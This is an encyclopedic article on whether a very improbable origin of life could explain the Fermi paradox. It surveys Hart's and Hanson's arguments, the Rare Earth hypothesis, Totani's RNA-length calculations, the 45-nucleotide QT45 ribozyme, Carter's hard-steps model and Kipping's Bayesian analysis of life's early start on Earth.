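# Rare Abiogenesis as a Solution to the Fermi Paradox

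## The silent sky and how rare life would have to be

Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living chemistry. It happened at least once, on Earth, more than 3.8 billion years ago, and nobody has confirmed that it happened anywhere else. One explanation is that abiogenesis is so improbable that almost every planet stays sterile, even if its climate is mild. If that is right, it would also solve the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the vast number of places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them.

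The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Its force comes from the size and age of the Milky Way, which has about 10¹¹ stars and is about 10¹⁰ years old. Even if civilizations seldom arise, they have had many chances to do so in a galaxy that large and old, and plenty of time to spread.

### Hart's argument from travel times

Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with an observation he called "Fact A": no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. He then asked how long a species capable of interstellar travel would need to reach the whole galaxy. Suppose it sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out ships of its own. With no pauses, the frontier crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists wait between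 voyages for about as long as a voyage takes, the time doubles to 1.3 million years, roughly one part in 8,000 of the galaxy's age. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the same calculation gives 13 million years, which is still only about a tenth of one per cent of the galaxy's age.

Interstellar travel need not require exotic engineering either. Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship cruising at a tenth of light speed would need to start with about nine times its own weight in fuel, including fuel for braking. He saw no reason several generations could not live and die on board.

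Hart also considered explanations of Fact A in which advanced civilizations prefer contemplation to travel, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep Earth as a kind of wildlife preserve. He replied that any such explanation must hold for every civilization in the galaxy, throughout that civilization's history, because a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy with colonies. He also thought it unlikely that other civilizations exist but have not yet reached Earth. The first spacefaring species would have taken some 10 billion years to appear, and humanity would have followed within two million years, which he considered too great a coincidence. He concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the galaxy. Rare abiogenesis could explain why, but Hart left the reason to future work in fields such as biochemistry and planet formation.

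Some critics argue that there is no paradox, because the search for extraterrestrial life has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in a review also titled *The Great Filter*, report this objection and reply that a civilization colonizing on a galactic scale would have been obvious by now. This reply applies only to civilizations that expand. The galaxy could still hold plenty of microbial life, and many civilizations that stay home and have weak radio transmitters, without anyone on Earth having noticed.

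### Hanson's chain of steps

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, extended the puzzle from the galaxy to the whole visible universe, and asked where along the road from dead matter to galactic colonization the difficulty lies. He listed nine stages, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA (a chain molecule related to DNA)
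3. simple single-celled life, such as bacteria
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. a colonization explosion, in which a civilization spreads through space at close to the speed of light

Specialists in each of these stages have a plausible story for how it could happen without much luck. If all the stories were right, the sky should show the work of civilizations everywhere. But astronomers explain what they see, from nearby stars to distant galaxies, by simple physical processes. Hanson inferred that at least one of the stories is wrong, and that the step it describes is far less probable than it looks. The Great Filter is his name for whatever makes lifeless matter extremely unlikely to lead to a civilization that spreads through space.

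Abiogenesis covers stages 2 and 3. If the improbability lies there, or in any other step that our ancestors have already passed, the filter is early. A late filter would lie in steps that humanity still faces, which would be bad news for our future.

Hanson suspected that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, because he thought people understand those steps least. In the same essay, he warned against attributing miracles to whatever nobody understands. We know so little about how life began that abiogenesis could be extremely improbable, but our ignorance is not evidence that it is.

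### How much improbability the silence requires

Let N be the number of stars in the observable universe, about 10²². Let *a* be the chance that a given star acquires a planet with life, and *r* the chance that such a planet produces an expanding civilization. The expected number of expanding civilizations is N × *a* × *r*. If none has appeared, this number cannot be much greater than one, so *a* × *r* must be about 10⁻²² or less.

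Hanson showed how a chain of moderately unlikely steps could reach such a figure. From the fossil record he estimated about nine hard steps, which are chance steps expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. He added two more hurdles, having the right kind of planet at the start and avoiding self-destruction at the end. If each of the eleven cuts the number of candidates by a factor of a hundred, together they cut it by a factor of 100¹¹, or 10²², and we would expect about one success among all the stars.

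Rare abiogenesis attributes most or all of that factor to the origin of life. Suppose that life begins only once per 10¹¹ stars, or once per galaxy the size of the Milky Way. That would explain why the Milky Way looks empty, but the observable universe would still contain about 10¹¹ planets with life. Hanson pointed out that we would then have to explain why no colonization wave has arrived from another galaxy. So either abiogenesis is rarer than about one in 10²² stars, or it shares the filter with other steps.

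Many astronomers instead assume that life is common. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumes that life arises on every habitable planet and adopts an estimate of 250,000 Earth-like habitats in the Milky Way, with an uncertainty range of about ten thousand to more than seven million. At that density, the universe would hold roughly 10¹⁶ planets with life, and almost the whole filter would have to lie in the steps after life begins.

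The figure of 10²² is stricter than necessary, though, because the sky could look empty even if expanding civilizations exist. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "loud" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly alter the regions they occupy. If such civilizations expanded slowly, the altered regions would appear in the sky as patches much larger than the full Moon. If they expand at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive soon after their own light does, so they already occupy most places from which anyone could see them. A young species like humanity can arise only in the remaining places, where the sky still looks untouched. In the model, loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume.

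Hanson and colleagues estimate that each loud civilization will end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, or very roughly one civilization per million galaxies. That range corresponds to a spacing of about 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years. Most galaxies in this count are small. The average has about 10⁸ stars, so the Milky Way counts as a thousand average galaxies. One civilization per million average galaxies is therefore one per 10¹⁴ stars, a much smaller filter than 10²².

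The table gives the factor by which the steps after abiogenesis must still cut the numbers, under each of the two requirements.

| Chance per star that life begins | If no other civilization has expanded in the observable universe | If one civilization expands per 10¹⁴ stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400,000 (every Earth-like habitat comes alive) | about 10¹⁶ | about 10⁸ |
| 1 in 10¹¹ (once per Milky Way) | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
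| 1 in 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | none |
| 1 in 10²² | none | none |

On the 2021 estimate, life that begins once per large galaxy is fairly close to rare enough, and the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence could plausibly account for the remaining factor of a thousand. Confidence in this result depends on the model's calibration. Hanson and colleagues set the birth rate of loud civilizations by treating humanity's present date as a typical date for one to begin, and nobody has observed a loud civilization to check that assumption against. The silence also puts no lower limit on how often life begins. It is compatible with a rate well below one in 10²², in a universe that extends far beyond what telescopes can reach.

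### Rare Earth is a claim about complex life

People often confuse rare abiogenesis with the Rare Earth hypothesis. *Rare Earth* (Ward and Brownlee, 2000) argued that bacteria-like life may be quite common in the universe but that complex life, such as animals, is rare. Brownlee told Stricherz (2000), in *The Terra Of Sol Alone*, that for 90 per cent of Earth's age "life was slime at the bottom of the ocean". Microbes tolerate boiling springs and other extreme settings, but animals need oxygen, which took more than two billion years to build up on Earth, and they need temperature and water to stay within narrow limits for all that time.

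On this view, several features of Earth and its surroundings provided the long period of stability. Plate tectonics, the slow movement of the slabs that make up Earth's crust, helps keep temperatures stable by regulating carbon dioxide in the air, and it builds land on which varied species can evolve. A large moon steadies the tilt of Earth's axis, which keeps the seasons moderate. Jupiter's gravity diverts comets and asteroids that might otherwise hit Earth. Ward and Brownlee added the right distance from the Sun, the right planetary mass and a quiet position in the galaxy, away from the violent centre but not so far out that stars lack the heavy elements that form rocky planets.

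Some of these conditions have held up better than others over twenty years of new data. In *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'* (2020), the planetary scientist Ramses Ramirez found that the argument about the Moon is probably still sound. Newer models of a moonless Earth give tilt swings of about 50 degrees, rather than the 85 in older ones, but the resulting climate would still be catastrophic for complex life. He judged Jupiter's role highly uncertain, since the planet may also have helped send comets and asteroids inward. Proposed starting dates for plate tectonics range from 4.2 billion to 0.85 billion years ago, so it is hard to say what started it or how often it happens elsewhere. The book was most wrong about how common planets are. Ward and Brownlee thought that 5 or 6 per cent of observed stars had any, but astronomers now believe that nearly all do.

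Multiplying the conditions together is also a problem because they may not be independent. Wilman and colleagues give the example of Jupiter, without which Earth might not have formed. Even if the conditions were fully independent, ten that each exclude 99 planets in 100 would leave about a hundred suitable planets among 10²² stars. Ward himself told PBS NOVA's *How Rare Is the Earth?* that, given the numbers, alien intelligence "absolutely has to be" out there somewhere, and that he and Brownlee had always avoided putting a figure on their equation. Rare Earth can explain why humanity has no neighbours within reach, but it is much less able to explain why the whole visible universe would be empty.

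Like Ward and Brownlee's argument, rare abiogenesis proposes that something that had to happen on Earth for us to exist happens on very few planets. But it places the bottleneck at the first appearance of life rather than in the long development from microbes to animals. If Ward and Brownlee are right, many planets carry microbes, and telescopes may eventually detect the gases those microbes release. If abiogenesis is the bottleneck, there should be many temperate, wet planets that are lifeless.

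Such planets would also count against a third proposal, the Gaian bottleneck, described by Wilman and colleagues. Under this hypothesis, young planets soon lose their habitable climates unless life quickly takes hold and starts regulating them, so a planet that has stayed habitable for billions of years should nearly always be inhabited.

Other explanations of the silence allow life and even intelligence to be common. Interstellar travel may be impractical, or civilizations may destroy themselves. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that conspicuous species tend to get wiped out, or that intelligent species keep quiet because they fear being wiped out.

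### Observation selection effects

All these arguments draw on the history of one planet, which is not a random sample. Observers can exist only where the conditions for observers were met, and the bias this creates in their evidence is called an observation selection effect. Similarly, every passenger on a train will say they caught it, however many people missed it, so their answers don't show how hard it was to catch.

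Ward and Brownlee conceded that their own reasoning has this weakness. They wrote that observers in the solar system have a strong bias towards picking out the factors that led to their own existence, and that "it is very difficult to do statistics with an N of 1". The same effect answers an obvious objection to rare abiogenesis, that life did begin on the one planet anybody has examined closely. Every observer will find that life began in their own past, whether life starts on half of all suitable planets or on one in 10²². Life on Earth is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to whether other planets are inhabited.

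## The case that life almost never begins

People who think abiogenesis is rare argue from chemistry, because life on Earth is a poor guide to how often life begins. They estimate how complex the first living thing had to be and how likely ordinary reactions were to assemble it by chance.

### From Monod to an infinite universe

The French biologist Jacques Monod wrote the best-known slogan for this view in *Chance and Necessity* (1970): "The universe was not pregnant with life, nor the biosphere with man." A set of reader's notes on the book, biblio-excerptise's *Chance and Necessity*, also quotes him as writing that there were "no legitimate grounds for either asserting or denying" that life started only once on Earth, against odds of almost nil. *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life* (Pascal, Pross and Sutherland, 2013) attributes a less cautious idea to him, that one extremely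 improbable event produced nearly all the basic features of life in a single step.

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, was just as unsure. In *Directed Panspermia*, Crick and Orgel (1973) thought that humanity might be alone or the galaxy might teem with life, and that nobody could tell which. In 1981 Crick wrote that the origin of life appeared "at the moment to be almost a miracle", but in the next sentence he warned against inferring that life could not have started on Earth by ordinary chemistry (both sentences are reproduced in Today in Science History).

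In *Atmospheric Evolution, the Drake Equation and DNA* (1982), Hart estimated the odds of life beginning on a suitable planet. He imagined a strand of "genesis DNA" that could start Darwinian evolution if it landed in the right chemical mixture. The strand was 600 nucleotides long, and each nucleotide, the unit of DNA and RNA chains, could be one of four kinds. Hart granted that nucleotides form easily and link into strands of that length. But even if all the nitrogen near Earth's surface went into such strands, and they reshuffled 30 times a second for 10 billion years, they would try at most 10⁶⁰ sequences. He supposed that 400 of the 600 positions could hold any nucleotide, 100 could hold either of two, and the remaining 100 each needed a specific one. One strand in 10⁹⁰ would then work, which gives a suitable planet one chance in 10³⁰ of producing life.

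Hart explained our existence with an analogy. Someone who sees a film of a coin landing heads 40 times in a row will normally conclude that the coin is biased. But if the film-maker recorded a trillion runs and showed only the successful one, the coin may well be fair. Hart believed that the universe is infinite. If so, life begins somewhere however low the odds are, and observers exist only on the planets where it does.

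The figure of 600 nucleotides is the weak point of the argument, because nobody knows how short the first genetic molecule could have been. A strand of 45 nucleotides has only about 10²⁷ possible sequences, and Hart's 10⁶⁰ attempts would produce each of them many times over on every suitable planet.

Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, attributed much more to chance. He suggested that it produced a primitive version of the molecular machinery that cells use to translate genes into proteins, complete with the means to copy itself. This machinery is elaborate, and it is hard to see how natural selection could have built it before it produced anything useful. In a deliberately generous toy calculation, Koonin found that chance could produce one particular RNA of about 102 nucleotides once in the observable universe. His minimal translation system needs about 1,800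 nucleotides, and the probability of it arising by chance is below 10⁻¹⁰¹⁸. He therefore relied on eternal inflation, a cosmological model in which space is infinite and every physically possible history happens somewhere.

David Krakauer, whose review the journal printed with the paper, objected that all life is inevitable in an infinite multiverse, however improbable its origin, so we would have little reason to favour one theory of that origin over another. Koonin accepted a more specific test, under which his strong hypothesis would fail if researchers showed that evolution can start in a simpler system and found a route from that system to translation.

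### Totani's calculation

The astronomer Tomonori Totani proposed a less improbable origin of life than Koonin did. *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2020) starts from the RNA world, the widely held idea that early life used RNA both to store information and to speed up reactions. An RNA molecule that speeds up reactions is called a ribozyme. Totani assumed that the first life was a ribozyme able to copy RNA, and that it grew by the random addition of single nucleotides.

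Nucleotides do not readily link up in water unless they carry a reactive chemical group that supplies the energy. The model therefore begins with a batch of these "activated" nucleotides, for example on the surface of clay. Each chain gains new units at a constant rate. By the time a typical chain has gained about one unit, the reactions have used up much of the batch and growth stalls. A chain of length L must fit L − 1 additions into that period. Its abundance is

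x(L) = x(1) × pᴸ⁻¹ / (L − 1)!

where x(1) is the abundance of single nucleotides and p, which is at most about one, is the average number of additions per chain. The factorial (L − 1)! is the product of all whole numbers up to L − 1, and it grows extremely fast. With p = 1, there is one 10-unit chain for every 360,000 single nucleotides, one 20-unit chain for every 10¹⁷, and one 40-unit chain for every 2 × 10⁴⁶.

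The chain also needs a working sequence. There are 4ᴸ possible sequences, and in Totani's baseline only one of them works, so the chance that a given chain is active is 1/4ᴸ. He then estimated the number of opportunities. One star in ten has a habitable planet, each planet has 10²⁵ activated nucleotides per batch, and a new batch forms every year for 500 million years. He also assumed that an active molecule, once formed, always goes on to start Darwinian evolution. Multiplying these figures gives 5 × 10³² opportunities per star. Treating L − 1 as L for simplicity, the number of stars needed for one origin of life is

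N = L! × 4ᴸ / (5 × 10³²)

According to the formula, a single star is enough if the first ribozyme needed only 21 nucleotides. A galaxy is enough for up to 27 nucleotides, and the observable universe for up to 32. A 40-nucleotide ribozyme would require about 10³⁹ stars, or 10¹⁷ times the number in the observable universe. Totani noted that RNA shorter than 25 nucleotides shows no specific function and that there is reasonable hope of finding a self-copying ribozyme above 40 to 60. The RNA-copying ribozymes then known, he added, were all longer than 100.

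Many of these inputs are guesses, and the supply of nucleotides could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. But the inputs would together have to be too low by a factor of 10¹⁷ before the observable universe could produce a 40-nucleotide ribozyme. The result depends more on how chains grow. If a fifth of them survive from each batch to the next, and growth is spread over five batches, the limit for the observable universe rises from 32 nucleotides to 42. Life could also be rarer than the estimate implies, because, as Totani pointed out, it may need two identical strands, one to copy the other, which would double the effective length.

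Totani also concluded that life probably either begins many times on each suitable planet or almost never begins. Raising the minimum number of nucleotides needed to start life by only 11 changes the expected result from one origin around every star to one in the whole observable universe. It would be quite a coincidence if the true minimum fell within that narrow range. He thought repeated origins fit poorly with the lack of any second origin on Earth or in a laboratory.

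### Why a larger universe still leaves us alone

Most cosmologists think the universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in its first instant. This would explain why space looks flat and uniform. Inflation had to last long enough to stretch a tiny patch to the size of the observable universe, and Totani considered it unlikely that inflation stopped at exactly that point. If it lasted twice as long, the universe would have 10⁷⁸ times the volume of the observable part and would hold about 10¹⁰⁰ stars. Random addition of nucleotides could then be expected to produce a working RNA 66 nucleotides long somewhere.

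If life begins on average once per 10³⁹ stars, a universe with 10¹⁰⁰ stars would have about 10⁶¹ origins, so life's existence would be no surprise. But an observer can see at most 10²² stars, and the chance of a second origin among them would be only about one in 10¹⁷. Nearly all observers would see no life beyond their own, as seems to be true for us.

Nobody can check whether inflation lasted that long. A vast universe also only makes rare abiogenesis possible. It would contain observers whether life began that rarely or on every wet planet, so our existence does not favour Totani's model over its rivals. The case therefore depends on two claims about chemistry, that the shortest self-copying RNA is fairly long and that no natural process made long RNA more effectively than adding nucleotides at random.

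### The 45-nucleotide ribozyme

In February 2026, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues published new evidence on the first claim in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself*. They began with about 10¹³ short random RNA sequences and repeatedly selected those that could join pieces of RNA along a template. Three unrelated ribozymes emerged after 11 rounds. The team mutated them, ran seven more rounds, and trimmed the best ribozyme to 45 nucleotides, naming it QT45. Earlier ribozymes that copy RNA have about 150 to 300 nucleotides, and none had made either of its own two strands.

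To copy itself, a ribozyme must first build its complementary strand and then use that strand as the template for a new ribozyme. QT45 performed both steps, in separate reactions in ice at −7 °C. After 72 days, the yield was 0.24 per cent for the complement and 0.17 per cent for the ribozyme. QT45 could build the complement from a random mixture of all 64 possible three-nucleotide units. To make itself, it needed a chosen set of those units and a ready-made six-nucleotide piece, because the ribozyme otherwise tended to stick to its template and block copying.

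So QT45 has not completed a replication cycle, in which the products of one round go on to make the next. It also did not work from prebiotic ingredients, since the researchers supplied the templates, the starter strands and the activated building blocks. Accuracy is another obstacle, as QT45 gets about 94 per cent of nucleotides right when it makes its complement. The team's model predicts that, at this accuracy, working ribozymes would make up less than 0.5 per cent of a replicating population. At 97.4 per cent, which a larger ribozyme has achieved, they would make up about 12 per cent. QT45 also probably decays faster than it can be copied, as its half-life is about 117 days in the study's standard conditions. Still, 18 rounds of selection is not many, and the team expects room for improvement.

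Based on which mutations QT45 tolerates, Gianni and colleagues also estimated that about one in 10¹⁶ random sequences should fold into a ribozyme of this type. Such ribozymes would be about 100 billion times more common than a single exact sequence of 45 nucleotides.

The calculation below is this reference's own and applies Totani's model to QT45. For L = 45, L! is 1.2 × 10⁵⁶ and 4ᴸ is 1.2 × 10²⁷. The second row replaces Totani's single working sequence with the QT45 team's frequency of working sequences. The third row also lets chains grow over five batches, with a fifth of the chains surviving each batch.

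| Assumptions for a 45-nucleotide ribozyme | Stars needed for one origin |
|---|---|
| Growth in one batch, one working sequence | 3 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Growth in one batch, one sequence in 10¹⁶ works | 2.5 × 10³⁹ |
| Growth over five batches, one sequence in 10¹⁶ works | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A modest change in how chains grow therefore matters far more than the discovery of QT45. The last row would give the observable universe about five million origins of life, but the Milky Way only a 1 in 20,000 chance of one. Hanson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there is about one expanding civilization per million galaxies. Their average galaxy has only about 10⁸ stars, so this means one per 10¹⁴ stars. By that estimate, life in the last row would still be rare enough to explain the silence.

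In the single-batch model, the observable universe would probably never make even one RNA of 45 nucleotides, whatever its sequence. If some other source supplied random RNA of that length, about a quarter of a milligram (10¹⁶ molecules at 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ grams each) would contain one copy of a QT-type ribozyme. The ribozyme would still need a nearby template and a supply of building blocks. But finding the right sequence looks manageable, and the dispute is mainly about whether long RNA forms at all.

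### Other routes to long RNA

One alternative is to join short chains. Chains of ten nucleotides are fairly common even in Totani's model, and five of them make a chain longer than QT45. Totani replied that joining works well only where short chains are concentrated, and that nobody had demonstrated the whole process from realistic starting conditions. Some experimenters have reported RNA of 40 or even 120 nucleotides, but others could not reproduce the results, and clumps of short chains are easy to mistake for long ones. Totani considered only chains of up to about 10 nucleotides well established. Gianni and colleagues are more optimistic and describe 45 nucleotides as close to what chemistry without enzymes may reach. In their experiments, RNA fragments sometimes joined without the ribozyme's help, though these fragments came from RNA that the researchers had already made.

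Life may also have had a simpler chemistry before RNA. Pascal and colleagues calculated that trying every 50-nucleotide sequence within a billion years would require making more than 4 × 10¹³ different sequences every second. They concluded that life did not begin in one leap. In their account, it grew out of networks of reactions that make more of their own ingredients. Such a network can persist even if its molecules soon break down, and its many copies give rare improvements many chances to occur. The network needs a constant supply of energy, such as visible or ultraviolet light.

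This is a reasonable research programme, but it isn't yet evidence that life begins easily. Pascal and colleagues argue that any scientific study of the origin of life must assume a series of steps that each had some chance of happening. But they allow that any given step may have been unlikely, and a few very unlikely steps could still make life extremely rare. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* (2026) also favours a stepwise origin, provided there was enough material, space and time. It concludes that without a sufficient mass of reacting chemicals, a very large number of worlds would be needed for life to begin.

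Hart replied that we should be reluctant to postulate an unknown process when known ones explain everything we observe. His own essay shows the risk of that rule. He argued that the true odds were even worse than one in 10³⁰, partly because DNA cannot copy itself without other complex molecules to catalyse the process. In the same year, biologists reported the first ribozymes, showing that a genetic molecule can also be a catalyst.

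In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) used information theory to put the first cell at 10⁹ bits. Chemistry could accumulate that many in 500 million years by gaining two bits a year and keeping them. If progress instead wanders back and forth at random, each run in one direction has to last about 250 million years. Neither figure is strong evidence that life rarely begins. The 10⁹ bits are the size of the compressed computer code for simulating a modern bacterium, whose genome contains only about 10⁶ bits. The sequence of QT45 takes 90 bits. The 250 million years is half the time available, and would be the same for a target of any size, because Endres set the speed of progress at the minimum needed to finish on time without setbacks. He also estimated that prebiotic chemistry could supply up to 100 bits per second. At that speed, his formula requires runs of only about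 three thousandths of a second. Endres called his estimates crude, set aside the argument from a vast universe, and still considered an unaided origin on Earth viable.

### Looking for a second origin

The most direct test would be to find life that began independently of ours. Because of a selection effect, any observers must have an origin of life in their past, but they need not have a second one nearby. Totani wrote that such a discovery would imply an unknown mechanism that links nucleotides much faster than random addition. The discovery would also make it more likely that the Great Filter lies in later steps, perhaps including some that humanity still faces.

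All known life descends from a last universal common ancestor (LUCA). *Some Factors from Theory, Simulation, Experiment and Proteomes in the Current Biosphere* infers from the absence of a second, unrelated form of life that life begins less than about once per billion years on a planet like ours. Even at about that rate, life could begin on most planets that stay habitable for several billion years. The inference may also be wrong. *The Cosmic Zoo* points out that the first organisms may have eaten the organic matter a second origin would have needed, or that separate lineages may have converged on the same biochemistry. The lack of a second form of life on Earth is therefore weak evidence that life rarely begins, just as the early date of life here is weak evidence that it often does.

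The best candidate for evidence of life beyond Earth comes from Mars. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from a mudstone in Jezero Crater. Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (2025) that the rock contains organic carbon and small spots probably rich in vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulfide. Microbes on Earth can produce both minerals as they feed on organic matter, but both can also form without life. The team therefore called the find a potential biosignature, which falls well short of a detection of life. Laboratory tests on Earth could probably reveal more, but the sample is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan to bring it back.

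Even proof of life on Mars might not establish a second origin. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and microbes may have travelled between the planets inside such rocks. Koonin predicted that any life on Mars would share its origin with ours. To show a separate origin, which mineral spots cannot do, biologists would probably need to find a different basic chemistry, such as another genetic molecule or amino acids that are mirror images of those in Earth's organisms.

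Travel between stars is much harder. Crick and Orgel thought that radiation would kill unprotected spores on the way. Relying on a private communication from the astronomer Carl Sagan, they also thought that probably no meteorite from another planetary system had ever reached Earth. They proposed instead that a civilization might have sent microbes here on purpose. This moves the origin of life to another planet without explaining it, but they noted that chemistry there may have been more favourable, for instance because of a mineral that is rare on Earth. Rare abiogenesis can explain the Fermi paradox only if life seldom spreads between stars by any route, because otherwise life from a single origin could fill a galaxy.

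Planets around other stars are thus a cleaner test than Mars, but finding no life on them would prove little. *What if We Find Nothing?* (Angerhausen et al., 2025) calculates that, if every observation were perfect, finding no life on about 40 planets would show with 99.9 per cent confidence that fewer than 20 per cent of similar planets are inhabited. Finding none on about 80 would lower that limit to 10 per cent. If the Milky Way has 250,000 Earth-like habitats, a 10 per cent limit would still allow nearly 25,000 inhabited planets. A null result could therefore refute the claim that life arises almost everywhere it can, but could not distinguish odds of one in a hundred from one in 10²². A confirmed detection would be much more informative, because if life arose on only one suitable planet in 10¹¹, a survey of 80 would have less than one chance in a billion of finding any.

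## The case that life begins easily, and what Earth's timeline shows

The main evidence that life begins easily is how soon it appeared on Earth. Zircons, small crystals that can outlast the rock they formed in, show that the planet had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. Geologists have reported layered mounds built by microbes in Greenland rocks 3.7 billion years old. A zircon from 4.1 billion years ago contains carbon with a mix of isotopes typical of living things, though researchers dispute what produced it.

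Genetic evidence suggests a still earlier start. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. The estimate is based on genes that had duplicated before LUCA's time, with fossils and isotope records used to calibrate their rate of change. In the study's reconstruction, LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, similar to a modern microbe, and an early immune system, and it lived among other organisms. Much evolution must have come before it, so life itself is older.

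The time available may have been even shorter than these dates imply. In *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World*, Abramov, Medvegy and colleagues (2026) simulated the bombardment of the young Earth and found that impacts repeatedly sterilized the whole planet until about 4.4 billion years ago. They place the RNA world at about 4.33 billion years ago.

Earth will probably stay habitable for more than 5 billion years in total, and life seems to have begun within the first 200 million. If the origin of life were extremely improbable, it could have happened at any point in that span, or more likely never. In a 2016 commentary on the Greenland fossils, Abigail Allwood concluded that life "is not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing".

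### Carter's objection

The standard reply comes from an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) describe his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. Evolution and the burning of a star are unrelated processes, so Carter saw no reason why they should take similar amounts of time.

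Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than stars age, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes about as long as a star lasts, the similarity between the two times is an unexplained coincidence. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before their star dies, probably with much of the available time already gone. He chose the third and suggested that one or two very unlikely steps cause the delay. One of his candidates was the origin of the genetic code.

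This reasoning weakens the argument from life's early start. Suppose that evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from the first microbes to intelligent observers, and that Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in 0.9 billion years. Then life had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago for observers to evolve in time. Planets where life starts too late never produce observers, so observers will find an early origin in their own past even if life almost never begins.

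### Why hard steps take similar times

In Carter's model, each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous step is complete. On planets where every step succeeds, the hardest steps take no longer on average than the other hard steps.

To see why, suppose there are two hard steps and the habitable period is divided into 100 equal parts. Let *a* be the chance that the first step happens in any given part, and *b* the chance for the second. The chance that the first happens in part 5 and the second in part 60 is then about *a* × *b*, and the same is true for parts 40 and 90, or any other pair in the right order. Making the first step a thousand times harder divides all these probabilities by a thousand, so success becomes rarer but all successful timetables remain equally likely.

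Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock is ten times harder than the one before. Only about one burglar in 10,000 would open all five in time. The table gives the average times in those successful cases.

| Lock | Usual time needed (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
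|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

In the lucky hours, the easy locks take about their usual time. The four-dial and five-dial locks take equally long, although the five-dial lock is ten times harder. A burglar who looked only at those hours could not tell which of the two was harder. For the same reason, the date of a hard step in Earth's history does not tell us how hard it was.

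Hard steps also tend to be evenly spaced. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the average date of the *m*th of *n* hard steps as *m*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. If life was the first of four hard steps in 5.3 billion years, it should have taken about 1.1 billion years on average. But the timing varies widely, and the first of four steps would fall within the first 0.2 billion years about one time in seven. An origin as early as Earth's is therefore only somewhat surprising if life begins rarely.

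### How much the prior decides

Researchers turn that surprise into a probability using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (how probable each hypothesis seemed before the evidence) and updates it with the evidence. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner applied this method to the origin of life in 2012. They tried three reasonable priors and got very different answers, according to Kipping's *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020).

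Suppose, for example, that the average wait for life on an Earth-like planet is somewhere between a million and a trillion years. Someone who considers all waiting times in that range equally probable is 99.9 per cent sure, before seeing any evidence, that the wait exceeds a billion years. Someone who instead considers all *rates* equally probable, from one origin per trillion years to one per million, is 99.9 per cent sure that the wait is shorter than a billion years. Both might say that they began with an open mind. Spiegel and Turner preferred a third option, which gives equal weight to each factor of ten. But the answer then depends on where the range ends, and nobody knows how rare life could be.

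### Kipping's odds

David Kipping got around the problem by comparing two extreme hypotheses, one that life begins very quickly on planets like Earth and the other that it typically takes far longer than such planets last. He calculated an odds ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. This ratio doesn't depend on the choice of prior over the possible rates.

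Let T be the length of the habitable period and t the delay before the first evidence of life. Suppose intelligence evolves slowly. If life begins fast, intelligence is the only hard step and is equally likely to arrive at any time, so the chance that it arrives within a particular stretch of length t is t/T. If life is slow too, each step must arrive within its own stretch of length t, and the chance that both do is 2t²/T². Dividing the first chance by the second gives T/(2t). Kipping showed that faster evolution of intelligence would only raise this ratio, so he treats it as a minimum.

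He set T at 5.304 billion years, the sum of the 4.404 billion years since the first oceans and the 0.9 billion still to come. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) added the new date for LUCA. The last column of the table shows the odds in favour of a slow origin after the evidence is taken into account, if they were 1,000 to 1 beforehand.

| Earliest evidence of life | Delay t (billion years) | Odds for a fast origin | Odds for a slow origin, starting from 1,000 to 1 |
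|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland fossils, 3.7 billion years ago | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 | about 260 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon, 4.1 billion years ago | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 | about 115 to 1 |
| LUCA, 4.2 billion years ago | 0.204 | 13 to 1 | about 77 to 1 |

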